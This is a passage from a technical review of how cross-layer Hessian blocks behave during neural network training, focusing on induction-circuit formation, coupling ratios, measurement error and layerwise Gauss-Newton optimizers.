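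$$\mathbb{E}\left[(J_i\delta_i)^\top H_u\,(J_j\delta_j)\right].$$

Subtracting the Gauss-Newton part from the full interaction leaves the model-curvature part. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) uses the same Gauss-Newton calculation, with a single random direction for both directions, to estimate the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The logit changes come from steps of 0.01 on either side of the current weights.

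For a whole block, starting with the model-curvature term is easier. This term is the Hessian of the sum $\sum_k g_k u_k$ over the logits $u_k$, averaged over the data, where the output errors $g$ are computed at the current weights and treated as constants. The averaged sum has the same gradient as the loss at those weights. Applying the random-vector procedure to the averaged sum gives the norm of the model-curvature term. Subtracting the sum's Hessian-vector products from those of the loss gives the products for the Gauss-Newton term.

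The norms of the two terms don't add up to the norm of the full block, because the terms can cancel, as they do partway through training in the two-weight model. Someone who measured only the full block's norm at that point would miss both terms.

### The coupling ratio

A cross-layer block may grow simply because all curvature is growing. The coupling ratio corrects for this. For whole blocks, it uses their norms:

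$$R_{ij} = \frac{\lVert H_{ij}\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert H_{ii}\rVert_F\,\lVert H_{jj}\rVert_F}} .$$

If all three norms double, the ratio stays the same. The same formula works for smaller blocks, such as those of single weight matrices. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar ratio, dividing the squared norm of a block between two groups of weights in one layer by the squared norm of one group's own block.

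The ratio also corrects for arbitrary differences in scale. Multiplying a head's output matrix by 10 and dividing its value matrix by 10 doesn't change the function the head computes. But it makes the block between that output matrix and a later head's key matrix 10 times smaller, and the output matrix's own block 100 times smaller, so the ratio stays the same. In linear and ReLU networks, one can shift scale between layers in the same way. The ratio can still change under more complicated transformations that preserve the function, such as mixing a head's internal dimensions unevenly.

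The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality keeps the ratio at or below 1 for the Gauss-Newton matrix alone, so a ratio above 1 for the full Hessian proves that model curvature is present. But the ratio can fall while the cross-layer block grows, as it did in the three-weight model, so anyone who reports the ratio should also report the three norms.

### Numerical error

Exact products take a lot of memory in large models. Granziol and Juarev approximate them by computing the gradient at two nearby points, at the cost of about two ordinary gradient calculations:

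$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $v$ has length 1. A large step $\varepsilon$ brings in higher derivatives, with an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. A small step means subtracting two almost identical gradients, which magnifies rounding error in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Balancing the two gives the best step,

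$$\varepsilon^\star \simeq \left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}{\lVert\nabla (D_v^3 L)\rVert}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}$ is the relative precision of the arithmetic and $D_v^3L$ is the third derivative of the loss along $v$.

| Arithmetic | Relative precision | Best step | Typical error in $Hv$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
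| 16-bit (bfloat16) | $3.9\times10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-2}$ |

These are rough guides. In a 160-million-parameter language model, Granziol and Juarev found clear structure in the Hessian only for step sizes between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, its eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix. It is therefore safer to try several step sizes and use a range in which the result is stable.

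The errors matter more for blocks with small norms. Multiplying a block by a random unit vector over 8,192 parameters gives a vector with a norm about 90 times smaller than the block's Frobenius norm. If the whole 16-bit error of $10^{-2}$ fell within the block, it could hide a block with a norm of nearly 1. For a small model, exact products in 32-bit arithmetic avoid the problem.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can ruin a finite-difference estimate. If the two gradients use different random choices, the formula multiplies the resulting difference by $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 500 for a step of $10^{-3}$. Turning dropout off or reusing the same random choices prevents this. The two gradients also have to come from the same data, as do the four losses in a four-loss difference.

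Using the same data doesn't remove all sampling error. A block measured on a limited sample is the true block plus noise, and the noise increases the expected squared norm. For $B$ independent examples, the increase is $1/B$ times the average squared distance between one example's block and the true block. If the examples' blocks start to differ more from one another at the transition, the measured norm could grow even if the true block's norm doesn't.

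*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* has a remedy. Compute two products with the same random vector but independent data samples, and take their inner product instead of squaring one of them. The noise then averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(H^{(1)}_{ij}v_j)^\top (H^{(2)}_{ij}v_j)\right] = \lVert H_{ij}\rVert_F^2 .$$

Gai and colleagues used the same data for every model and random vector, so that differences between models didn't come from different inputs. Using the same two samples at every checkpoint would combine both advantages.

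### A proposed experiment

The following protocol is a proposal, not a description of published work. It uses the two-layer, attention-only language model from Hoogland and colleagues, which has eight heads per layer and residual-stream vectors of length 256. In each head, the key matrix and the output matrix are both 256 by 32, so each has 8,192 parameters.

The main Hessian block to measure is the one between the previous-token head's output matrix and the induction head's key matrix. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, found that K-composition with the previous-token head is the main influence on where the induction head attends.

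**Checkpoints.** The measurements have to start early. Hoogland and colleagues found that the future previous-token and induction heads begin to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Induction heads form between steps 8,500 and 17,000. One could save a checkpoint every 500 steps up to 6,000, every 250 steps from there to 17,000, and four more between then and the end of training at step 50,000, for a total of 60.

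Several runs are necessary because the circuit varies with the training seed. In two of the four runs by Wang and colleagues, the model developed two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while in the other two it developed one of each. The heads also differed in position within their layers, and some runs had no stage in which the local learning coefficient fell. One should identify the heads separately in each run and align the runs by when the induction score starts to rise.

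Measuring all 64 of the model's pairs of one first-layer head and one second-layer head provides controls and guards against following the wrong pair if the circuit's heads change during training. This takes little compute, because a random vector in one key matrix gives that matrix's blocks with all eight first-layer output matrices at once. Some pairs outside the circuit are also related, because the multigram heads compose across layers too. The composition scores between a first-layer head that attends to the current token and the second-layer multigram heads rise steeply towards the end of the induction stage, then fall. These pairs belong in a separate group from the controls.

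**Directions.** For the signed interaction, $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ can be the changes in the two matrices between the current checkpoint and step 17,000. The four-loss version then compares the losses with the output matrix, the key matrix, both or neither replaced by their later versions. One should measure the interaction both on ordinary text and on repeated tokens alone, because only some ordinary tokens depend on the circuit.

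One can isolate the coupling through the keys by treating the previous-token head's output as a constant everywhere except where the induction head computes its keys. This leaves the forward pass unchanged but removes the derivatives along the other routes.

A one-layer comparison model shows how much within-layer curvature grows over the same period without the two-layer circuit. A two-layer model with smeared keys is a better comparison for the cross-layer blocks, because it has those blocks but can match repeated tokens without K-composition.

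The exact block has 67 million entries and takes 8,192 Hessian-vector products to compute, one for each parameter of the key matrix. With 100 sequences per product, as in a training batch, this takes about a third as much compute as the whole training run, which is too much for every checkpoint but reasonable for two or three. Random vectors require far fewer products. Using 50 of them for each of the 16 key and output matrices, on two data samples, takes 1,600 products per checkpoint. Covering all 60 checkpoints would take as much compute as just under four training runs, which is feasible for a model this small, and would also provide the within-matrix norms for the coupling ratio.

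One can then check the random estimates against the exact blocks. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) describes a similar check on a 125-million-parameter model, comparing random-vector estimates of the Hessian's diagonal with exact values for 768 parameters of one query matrix. A trial that needs even less compute could use the transformer that Muşat and colleagues trained on item-label pairs, but that model has only one head per layer, so it has no unrelated heads to act as controls.

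If the small models are a good guide, the signed interaction should become more negative before the loss falls, pass through zero during the fall and then turn positive. Several other results are possible:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The circuit's model-curvature block grows before the induction score rises, and grows more than the control blocks, in most seeds | Support for growth in absolute size |
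| The circuit's coupling ratio also rises relative to the controls | Support for relative growth |
| The circuit's block and the control blocks grow by similar factors | A general rise in curvature or composition, with no specific sign of this circuit |
| The block grows only once the induction head works, mostly in its Gauss-Newton term | Coupling that follows the circuit's formation and gives no early warning |
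| The blocks grow just as much with smeared keys | Growth that doesn't depend on K-composition |
| The circuit's block and both of its terms stay flat throughout | Evidence against the growth claim for this circuit |

A flat result would refute the prediction only if the measurements were precise enough to detect growth. One could set a threshold in advance, such as a doubling of the norm, and add random vectors and data until the error bars are clearly smaller than that increase.

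## Direct measurements of cross-layer blocks

Several groups have measured cross-layer blocks, but in different networks or at different points in training from the experiment just proposed. Their results seem to conflict. In a trained language model, the cross-layer blocks together outweigh the within-layer blocks, while in small classifiers they shrink during training. Much of the conflict arises because the groups measured different things.

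### Two trained language models

Granziol and Juarev tested the block-diagonal approximation on two language models. As described earlier, they compared the Hessian's product with a random probe vector to its product with a copy of that vector restricted to one layer. If the approximation were exact, the two products would agree in that layer, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

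The two models were Qwen-0.6B, a small general-purpose model, and a DeepSeek coding model that the researchers had fine-tuned on programming problems, using only the loss on the solutions. The table gives averages over layers, with standard deviations.

| | Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | DeepSeek, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 24 |
| Length of the difference | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.0044 ± 0.0044 |
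| Relative error | 0.941 ± 0.059 | 1.214 ± 0.150 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.311 ± 0.120 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

Granziol and Juarev conclude that layers are strongly coupled and that this coupling persists or worsens under fine-tuning. The conclusion about fine-tuning doesn't follow, because the two models also differ in architecture, data and numerical set-up.

The two reported measures can also check each other. The following analysis is not in the paper. Let $m$ be the layer's response to its own part of the probe, and $c$ the contribution from all other layers, so that the full product in that layer is $m + c$. Write $e$ for the relative error and $k$ for the cosine similarity. Expanding the squares gives

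$$e^2 + k^2 = 1 + \frac{(m^\top c)^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2\, \lVert m+c\rVert^2} .$$

The vector $m$ depends only on the probe's entries inside the layer, and $c$ depends only on those outside. These entries are random and independent, so unless a few directions dominate the layer's curvature, $m$ and $c$ should be nearly orthogonal and the sum should be close to 1.

For Qwen, the squares of the two averages sum to 0.98. Adding the variance across layers, which squaring the averages leaves out, brings the sum to 1.00. So the Qwen numbers look like a real measurement of curvature, and one can calculate the typical size of a block from them.

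The other 27 layers together contribute 8 to 9 times as much squared length as the layer itself, or about 0.3 times as much each. An average cross-layer block therefore has a little over half the norm of a within-layer block. The relative error reaches 0.94 because 27 such contributions add up. In a two-layer model with the same ratio between blocks, it would be about 0.5.

This estimate assumes that all layers have similar curvature, and it could result from many moderately coupled pairs of layers or a few strongly coupled ones. It also isn't evidence of composition, because a ratio of one half is below the limit of 1 for the Gauss-Newton term. The coupling could therefore come entirely from layers that change the outputs in similar ways.

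For DeepSeek, the sum is 1.47, or 1.51 with the variance included. Numerical noise is a simpler explanation for this than cancellation between layers. Two unrelated noise vectors of equal length would have a relative error of 1.41 and a cosine of 0, not far from the measured values. With exact arithmetic, the sum would mean that in a typical layer the other layers' contribution cancels most of the layer's own response. A random probe makes such cancellation no more likely than reinforcement, because reversing the probe's signs outside the layer turns one into the other.

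The set-up also makes noise likely. Granziol and Juarev used mixed-precision arithmetic for this model and kept it in training mode, which leaves any dropout switched on. Their typical error for 16-bit arithmetic is about 0.01 for a whole product. Spread evenly over 24 layers, this error alone would produce a difference of about 0.003 between the two products in each layer. The measured difference is 0.0044.

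The last layer was an exception, with a much higher cosine similarity. Granziol and Juarev attribute this to the absence of layers after it. A layer with unusually strong within-layer curvature would also stand out from the noise.

The DeepSeek model may still have real coupling between layers. The measurements are consistent with noise hiding the layer's own response while the other layers contribute about as much as the noise. In that case, the size of the within-layer blocks is unknown, so the result is weak evidence about how cross-layer and within-layer blocks compare.

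### Image classifiers and the inverse Hessian

*Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models* (2023) reports a similar result for two convolutional image classifiers, LeNet-5 and a variant of VGG-11. It summarises the interaction between each pair of layers as a single number. By this measure, the block-diagonal approximation was "very rough" for the Hessian but seemed more reasonable for its inverse.

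The distinction matters because optimizers and influence functions use the inverse. Both findings can be true at once. For example, suppose a model has 28 layers with one parameter each, and every within-layer entry is 1 and every cross-layer entry is 0.5, roughly the ratio estimated for Qwen. In the inverse, the cross-layer entries are only 3.6% as large as the within-layer entries.

Those small cross-layer entries still matter when parameters change together. If all 28 parameters change by the same amount, the exact inverse multiplies the change by 0.069. Keeping only the within-layer entries of the inverse multiplies it by 1.93, which is 28 times too large. Practical methods invert each within-layer block separately instead of starting from the exact inverse, and in this example that multiplies the change by 1.

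### Small classifiers followed through training

*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, by Dong and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence of how a cross-layer block changes during training. It plots every Hessian entry of a network with one hidden layer of 8 ReLU units, from initialisation to convergence.

In a version that classifies CIFAR-100 images, the first layer has about 25,000 weights and the second has 800, so cross-layer entries make up only 6% of the Hessian and are easy to overlook. For the training experiment, Dong and colleagues switched to 5,000 random inputs with 500 dimensions and 500 classes. Each layer then has 4,000 weights, and half of the Hessian's entries are cross-layer.

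With cross-entropy loss, the cross-layer block started with regular stripes, which disappeared during training. The patterns within each layer remained. With squared loss, no such stripes appeared.

The stripes come from the model-curvature term. A hidden unit's incoming weights have a non-zero mixed derivative only with the output weights that read from the same unit, and these non-zero entries sit at regular intervals in the matrix. The output errors multiply each entry. Dong and colleagues attribute the fading to the errors going to zero, as expected from the general formula for this term.

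Their explanation leaves out the Gauss-Newton term, which can connect a hidden unit's incoming weights to any output weight. This term also shrinks toward zero as the predictions become certain, so both parts of the block vanish when a network memorises its training labels.

This result is hard to apply to an induction circuit. The inputs were random and unrelated to the labels, so there was no general rule to learn and no circuit to form. A language model also can't reduce its errors to zero on ordinary text.

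The plots also show absolute values, and the within-layer entries may have shrunk too. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) plots the Hessian of another 8-unit network at 1%, 50% and 100% of training. The top of the colour scale fell from 0.14 to 0.10 to 0.04, which suggests that the largest entries of the Hessian became much smaller. A cross-layer block in such a network can fade while its coupling ratio stays the same.

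*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) extends the observation from networks with a single hidden layer to a deeper one. At initialisation, blocks between adjacent layers and between distant layers are both visible, and both vanish during training. This setting still differs from a transformer learning to compose attention heads.

### Why many output classes don't settle the question

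Papers in this area often describe the Hessian as nearly block-diagonal, but the blocks they mean may be much smaller than a layer. In the two-layer network that Dong and colleagues studied, each of the 508 blocks belongs to one hidden unit or one output class. Entries between two units in the same layer therefore count as off-diagonal, although a layer-by-layer approximation would keep them.

Ronan Collobert reported this finer structure in 2004. He trained a network with 10 hidden units to separate two classes. With cross-entropy, the entries between different hidden units were small, while with squared loss they were not. For hidden units $i$ and $j$, the entries contain

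$$p(1-p)\, v_i v_j\, \sigma'(w_i^\top x)\, \sigma'(w_j^\top x)\, x x^\top ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $i$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. Collobert argued that training pushes $p$ towards 1, so the factor $p(1-p)$ pushes these entries towards zero.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated this explanation but called it informal. Dong and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later rejected it. They pointed out that the same factor also multiplies the entries within each unit's own block, so it can't explain why the entries outside those blocks are smaller. They also found the structure at initialisation, before training had changed $p$.

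The same objection applies to cross-layer blocks. The factor can shrink their Gauss-Newton part in absolute terms, but it also shrinks the within-layer blocks.

Dong and colleagues instead trace the structure to the number of output classes, $C$. At initialisation, a linear classifier assigns each class a probability of about $1/C$. Hessian entries within one class's block then scale with $1/C$, and those between two classes scale with $1/C^2$. The ratio of between-class to within-class entries is $1/(C-1)$, which is 1 for two classes and 0.002 for 500.

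Dong and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and $C$ output classes. They proved that the ratio of the squared norm of a block between two hidden units to that of one unit's own block falls like $1/C$. The corresponding ratio for two output classes falls like $1/C^2$. The theorem assumes random weights and Gaussian inputs, with the number of examples and the input dimension both growing to infinity. It doesn't explain the structure that Collobert found with only two classes, and they leave that case open.

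They suggest that their result may help explain the Hessians of language models, which choose between tens of thousands of tokens or more. But their theorem covers only blocks within a single layer, and they only conjecture that the architecture also suppresses cross-layer blocks under squared loss. The Qwen result is a reason for caution, because that model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, yet its cross-layer blocks are on average about half as large as its within-layer blocks.

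### Depth, training time and influence functions

The experiments by Hong and colleagues on handwritten digits measured cross-layer curvature together with its practical importance. Their measure of cross-layer mass is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert G - G_{\text{block}}\rVert_F}{\lVert G\rVert_F},$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $G_{\text{block}}$ keeps only its within-layer blocks. Besides falling slightly over training, it rose strongly as they increased the depth of the network from 1 to 4 to 8.

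The rise in $\rho$ with depth could occur just because deeper models have more pairs of layers, even if individual pairs are no more strongly coupled. For example, if all within-layer blocks have the same norm and every coupling ratio is 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.45 with two layers and 0.82 with nine.

To find out what is lost with each approximation, Hong and colleagues started with the exact Hessian and simplified it in four steps. They first dropped the model-curvature term, then the cross-layer blocks. Next they simplified the eigenvectors of each remaining block, which gives the method called EK-FAC, and finally the eigenvalues too, which gives K-FAC.

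The study measured two kinds of error caused by approximating the Hessian. To measure error in the inverse, it multiplied gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the result was from the original gradient. To measure error in attribution, it used influence functions to predict the effect of training on random halves of the data, then compared the predicted ranking with the actual one. This required 5,000 retrained networks per setting.

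The table gives each step's share of the total change between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, for a network of depth 8 with 16 units per layer.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Attribution loss, 10 epochs | Attribution loss, 100 epochs | Attribution loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop model curvature | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 71.6% | 19.4% | 5.2% |
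| Drop cross-layer blocks | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| Simplify eigenvectors | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% | −2.3% (a gain) | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Simplify eigenvalues | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% | 17.6% | 24.0% | 39.2% |

Dropping the cross-layer blocks caused at most 13% of the error, but by the end it caused nearly half of the attribution loss. An approximation with a small numerical error can therefore still lose information that matters for a particular use.

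Measured cross-layer mass fell slightly while the share rose from 13% to 47%, so the rise is not evidence that cross-layer coupling grew. The percentages are also shares of a total that shrank, because all the methods gave more similar results late in training. As dropping model curvature did less damage, the other steps' shares had to rise.

The order of the steps affects the early result because removing the model-curvature term first also removes its cross-layer part. The second step then removes only the Gauss-Newton part of the cross-layer blocks. At 10 epochs, the first step accounts for 72% of the attribution loss. Some of that loss may come from discarding the term that describes composition between layers, but it is unclear how much, because tanh networks also have model curvature within layers. Removing the cross-layer blocks directly from the exact Hessian would better measure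 their effect.

At 100 epochs, the cross-layer step accounted for 9% of the attribution loss at depth 1, 25% at depth 4 and 26% at depth 8. Hong and colleagues caution that the uncertainty is considerable early in training and in deep networks. They discarded eigenvalues below a fixed threshold when inverting the matrices, and didn't test how much the results depend on it.

### Plotted Hessians of transformers

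The published plots for transformers show less about how the Hessian changes during training. Petrov and colleagues trained a small image classifier with one transformer layer on handwritten digits and plotted its Hessian before and after training. The overall scale of the entries increased, and the value matrix's own block remained the largest.

This is the opposite of the fading in the small ReLU classifiers. But a model with one transformer layer has no blocks between attention heads in different layers. The closest equivalents are the blocks between its attention weights and its feed-forward weights, and the published description doesn't give their growth separately.

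Ormaniec and colleagues plotted the Hessian of a minimal transformer, but not how it changes during training. Their work on deeper models shows why absolute block sizes are hard to compare. When they scaled the inputs to transformers without softmax by a factor $\sigma$, the within-layer blocks they measured grew in proportion to $\sigma^6$ with one layer, $\sigma^{18}$ with two and $\sigma^{54}$ with three.

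The exponents follow from the architecture. The output of a linear attention layer is cubic in its input, so it scales as $\sigma^3$. A second layer cubes that result, and Gauss-Newton curvature squares it. Real transformers contain softmax and normalisation, which limit this effect. Still, if the residual stream grows during training, curvature may increase throughout the model for reasons unrelated to any circuit.

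Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of the full Hessian for several transformers, including a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. At initialisation, the eigenvalues were spread roughly symmetrically around zero. Later in training, most of the negative eigenvalues had disappeared.

This pattern is compatible with strong cross-layer curvature at the start. In a two-layer model whose Hessian has only cross-layer entries, the eigenvalues come in pairs of opposite sign, like the $+1$ and $-1$ of the two-weight example at zero. But negative curvature within layers could produce a similar spread, and a list of eigenvalues doesn't show which blocks they come from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues separated the Hessian into blocks but analysed only the within-block parts.

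### Comparing the measurements

| Study | Network | Point in training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granziol and Juarev | Qwen-0.6B | Trained model | Other layers' contribution divided by the full product | 0.94 |
| Dong and colleagues | One hidden layer, random data | Start to convergence | Absolute size of entries | Cross-layer stripes fade |
| Hong and colleagues | Tanh networks, digits | 10 to 1,000 epochs | Cross-layer part of the Gauss-Newton matrix divided by the whole | Slight fall |
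| Petrov and colleagues | One transformer layer, digits | Before and after | Absolute size of entries | Overall scale grows |

These results are compatible because absolute curvature can rise in one architecture and fall in another, and the ratio of cross-layer to within-layer blocks may stay about the same in both. The Qwen result describes a model at one point in training, so it can't show whether the model's coupling rose or fell earlier.

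The relative measures in the table also become insensitive when there are many layers. In the example with nine layers, doubling every coupling ratio from 0.5 to 1 raises $\rho$ only from 0.82 to 0.94. A small change in these measures can therefore reflect a large change in coupling. The ratio for a single pair of layers doesn't have this problem, but none of the four studies tracked it through training.

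### No direct test of the growth claim

As of early December 2026, two searches of arXiv had found no study that tracks cross-layer Hessian blocks during the formation of an induction circuit or any other abrupt transition. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so a blog post or code repository could contain such a result.

Each existing study covers only part of the question. Muşat and colleagues tracked the 19 pseudo-parameters of their simplified model while an induction head formed, but did not track the Hessian. Dong and colleagues tracked a cross-layer block through training, but in a network without attention. Granziol and Juarev measured coupling in language models, but only after training.

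Adding a few checkpoints to one of these studies might not be enough to detect a peak in the cross-layer block. In the three-parameter model of the induction circuit, the cross-layer entry peaks during the transition, so measurements before and after the transition would both be close to zero. If a peak lasts for 1% of training, there is about a 10% chance that one of ten evenly spaced checkpoints falls within it.

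The eigenvalue measurements on GPT-2 were taken at initialisation and at 25%, 50% and 100% of training, so a transition in the first few per cent would fall between the first two measurements.

Comparing widely spaced checkpoints can also combine the effects of separate events. In the OLMo and OLMoE models that Xu studied, the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens. Attention sinks, in which heads put much of their attention on the first token, reached their halfway point much later, at 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE. If OLMo's cross-layer blocks were larger at 300 billion tokens than at 10 billion, either the induction circuit or the attention sinks could be responsible.

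Frequent checkpoints won't help if the measurement covers too many parameters at once. In the two-layer language model from the proposed experiment, each layer has 32 attention matrices of equal size, so the block between the layers contains 1,024 pairs. If all pairs contribute equally to the norm at first, and the block between one output matrix and one key matrix then grows tenfold, the norm of the whole cross-layer block would rise by only about 5%.

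## Experiments that leave out cross-layer terms

The size of a cross-layer block doesn't show how much it matters. One way to find out is to leave the block out and see what gets worse. Optimizer researchers have done this during training, and compression researchers have measured how layers interact in trained models. Their results seem to conflict, because language models train almost as fast without cross-layer curvature, but compressing several layers together can do much more damage than expected from compressing each layer alone.

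### Language models trained with within-layer curvature

The strongest evidence that within-layer curvature is enough comes from Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*. They trained 12-layer language models with 150 million parameters, using two versions of a Gauss-Newton step. With $G$ the Gauss-Newton matrix and $g$ the gradient, the full version looks for the change in all parameters that minimises

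$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta .$$

The layerwise version solves a separate problem for each layer $l$, with the other layers fixed, and then merges the results:

$$g_l^\top \delta_l + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_l^\top G_{ll}\,\delta_l .$$

Neither version stores $G$. Both replace the model with its first-order approximation around the current weights and the loss with its second-order expansion. They then minimise the resulting approximate loss with many steps of Muon, another optimizer. With a batch of 240 million tokens, the full version takes about 1,800 Muon steps for each update of the real model.

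Each update ends with a line search, which tries several fractions of the proposed change and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The full version tries five fractions, from 1 down to 1/4. The layerwise version needed smaller fractions to train stably, so it tries ten, down to about 1/23.

The table compares both versions with SOAP, a practical optimizer that approximates the curvature of each layer more cheaply.

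| Method | Steps to reach a loss of 3.25 | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 78 | 120 million | 9.4 billion |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |

The layerwise version, which has no cross-layer blocks, achieved 90% of full Gauss-Newton's reduction in steps relative to SOAP, using settings tuned for the full version. In separate runs with 3 billion tokens in total, the two versions reached similar losses at batch sizes of 12 and 40 million tokens.

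The difference between 54 and 78 steps is only a rough measure of how much the cross-layer blocks help, because the batch sizes differ. The layerwise version might have needed fewer steps with 240 million tokens per step. On the other hand, Abreu and colleagues suspect that Muon doesn't find the exact minimum of the approximate problem. If so, the full version may not have fully used the cross-layer blocks.

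### How a line search can replace missing blocks

The two-weight model from the introduction, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, shows why the layerwise version needs small fractions of its update. Suppose both weights are 0.1. Solving for each weight separately raises both by 9.9, because each corrects the whole error by itself. Solving for both together raises each by 4.95 (the smallest change that solves the full problem). The two updates differ only in length, so a line search can make them equivalent. A fraction of 0.088, one of the ten tried in the layerwise version, brings the product $ab$ to 0.95 in a single update.

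As in the deep linear networks described earlier, the layerwise update can overshoot by a factor as large as the number of layers, which is 12 here. The fraction that would correct this, 1/12, is within the range of the layerwise line search but below the smallest fraction in the full version. The line search also uses the true loss, which depends on how the layers interact along the merged update, so each layerwise step includes some cross-layer information, but only enough to set the step's length. When the two weights differ in size, the layerwise and full updates can also differ in direction, and then changing the length doesn't make them equal.

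Theory suggests that this correction can sometimes be enough. *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, a 2020 paper on very wide networks, proves that layerwise approximations can converge as fast as exact natural gradient descent under specific conditions. But networks this wide behave almost like linear functions of their parameters throughout training. Their layers don't learn to compose in new ways, so the theory doesn't cover circuit formation.

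Earlier experiments also found little benefit from cross-layer terms. In *Block-Diagonal Hessian-Free Optimization for Training Neural Networks*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2017) compared block-diagonal and full Gauss-Newton curvature on an autoencoder, a recurrent network and an image classifier. The block-diagonal version converged and generalised better. However, only the recurrent network had one block per layer. The autoencoder had two blocks, one each for the encoder and decoder, and the classifier had three, each covering a group of layers, so the block-diagonal version kept many cross-layer terms in these two models. Both versions also stopped their solvers early, which may account for some of the block-diagonal version's advantage, because smaller problems are easier to solve in few iterations.

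Others tried adding cross-layer terms back to K-FAC. *Two-Level K-FAC Preconditioning for Deep Learning* (2020) adds a coarse correction that shifts each layer's update by a single number. In *Analysis and Comparison of Two-Level KFAC Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues tested several such corrections, found no real improvement, and concluded that discarding the off-diagonal blocks is safe. Their results support this for coarse interactions between whole layers, but a correction this coarse can't represent how one head's output directions match another head's keys.

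### Why fast training doesn't settle the question about transitions

None of these experiments tests the part of the cross-layer block that is specific to composition. Both the full and layerwise versions in the language-model experiment use Gauss-Newton curvature, which omits the model-curvature term. Within one update, the first-order approximation adds the effects of changing an induction head's keys and an earlier head's values, but it leaves out the effect of the product of the two changes, which enters only when the next update starts from the new weights.

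Abreu and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps all higher-order terms of the loss, and it made little difference. This variant still uses the first-order approximation of the model, so it leaves out composition too.

Gauss-Newton methods can succeed even when the model-curvature term they omit is large, because including it can make the step worse. In the two-weight model with both weights at 0.1, the cross-layer entry is −0.98, almost all of it from model curvature. An exact Newton step, which uses the whole Hessian, moves both weights from 0.1 to −0.002, close to the saddle at zero, because Newton's method converges to points with zero gradient whether or not the loss is low there. A Gauss-Newton step moves the weights towards the solution.

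Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, give a more general explanation for the advantage of Gauss-Newton. Let $r$ be the vector of differences between predictions and targets, $J$ the Jacobian of the model's outputs, and $\tau$ training time. With squared loss, and if the model can change each of its predictions independently, the errors follow

$$\frac{dr}{d\tau} = -JJ^\top r \quad\text{(gradient descent)}, \qquad \frac{dr}{d\tau} = -r \quad\text{(Gauss-Newton)}.$$

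Under gradient descent, errors shrink slowly in directions where the outputs barely respond to the parameters. Gauss-Newton removes this dependence, so all errors shrink at the same rate. In the two-weight model, $JJ^\top$ is $a^2 + b^2$, or 0.02 when both weights are 0.1. This small factor causes the slow start under gradient descent, and Gauss-Newton training has no such plateau. A Gauss-Newton optimizer may therefore skip the abrupt transition that the experiment would need to examine.

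Best McKay and colleagues found that Gauss-Newton beat Newton's method on regression, physics and control problems. Their version of Newton's method sets negative eigenvalues of the Hessian to zero, a common way to avoid saddles. At the start of training in the two-weight model, the only negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which both weights rise together. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether an optimizer could benefit from following negative curvature between layers.

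It is also unclear whether induction heads formed before or after the two versions of Gauss-Newton began in the language-model runs. All of these runs started after a warm-up with AdamW, a standard optimizer, on 5% of the planned data, or about 150 million tokens for the 150-million-parameter models. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts when induction heads form, but the result depends on the batch size during the warm-up. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives 71 million tokens for batches of 32 sequences, 170 million for 128 and 630 million for 1,024.

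Abreu and colleagues report losses and step counts, but no induction scores or measures of in-context learning. Even if the circuit formed during the comparison, the effect of leaving out cross-layer blocks on it can't be determined from the final loss. The layerwise version took 24 more steps, but it could have fallen behind gradually throughout training or mostly while one circuit formed. A method that handles a transition badly can also still reach a good final loss, because the circuit can form without the optimizer using cross-layer curvature, as it does under plain gradient descent.

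The final loss also doesn't show what each head does. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trains small transformers to follow cycles with different skip lengths, and suggests that Muon may activate all the heads at once, so that different heads learn closely related skips instead of sharing what they learn. Both versions of Gauss-Newton use Muon internally, so models trained with them might form circuits differently from models trained with Adam.

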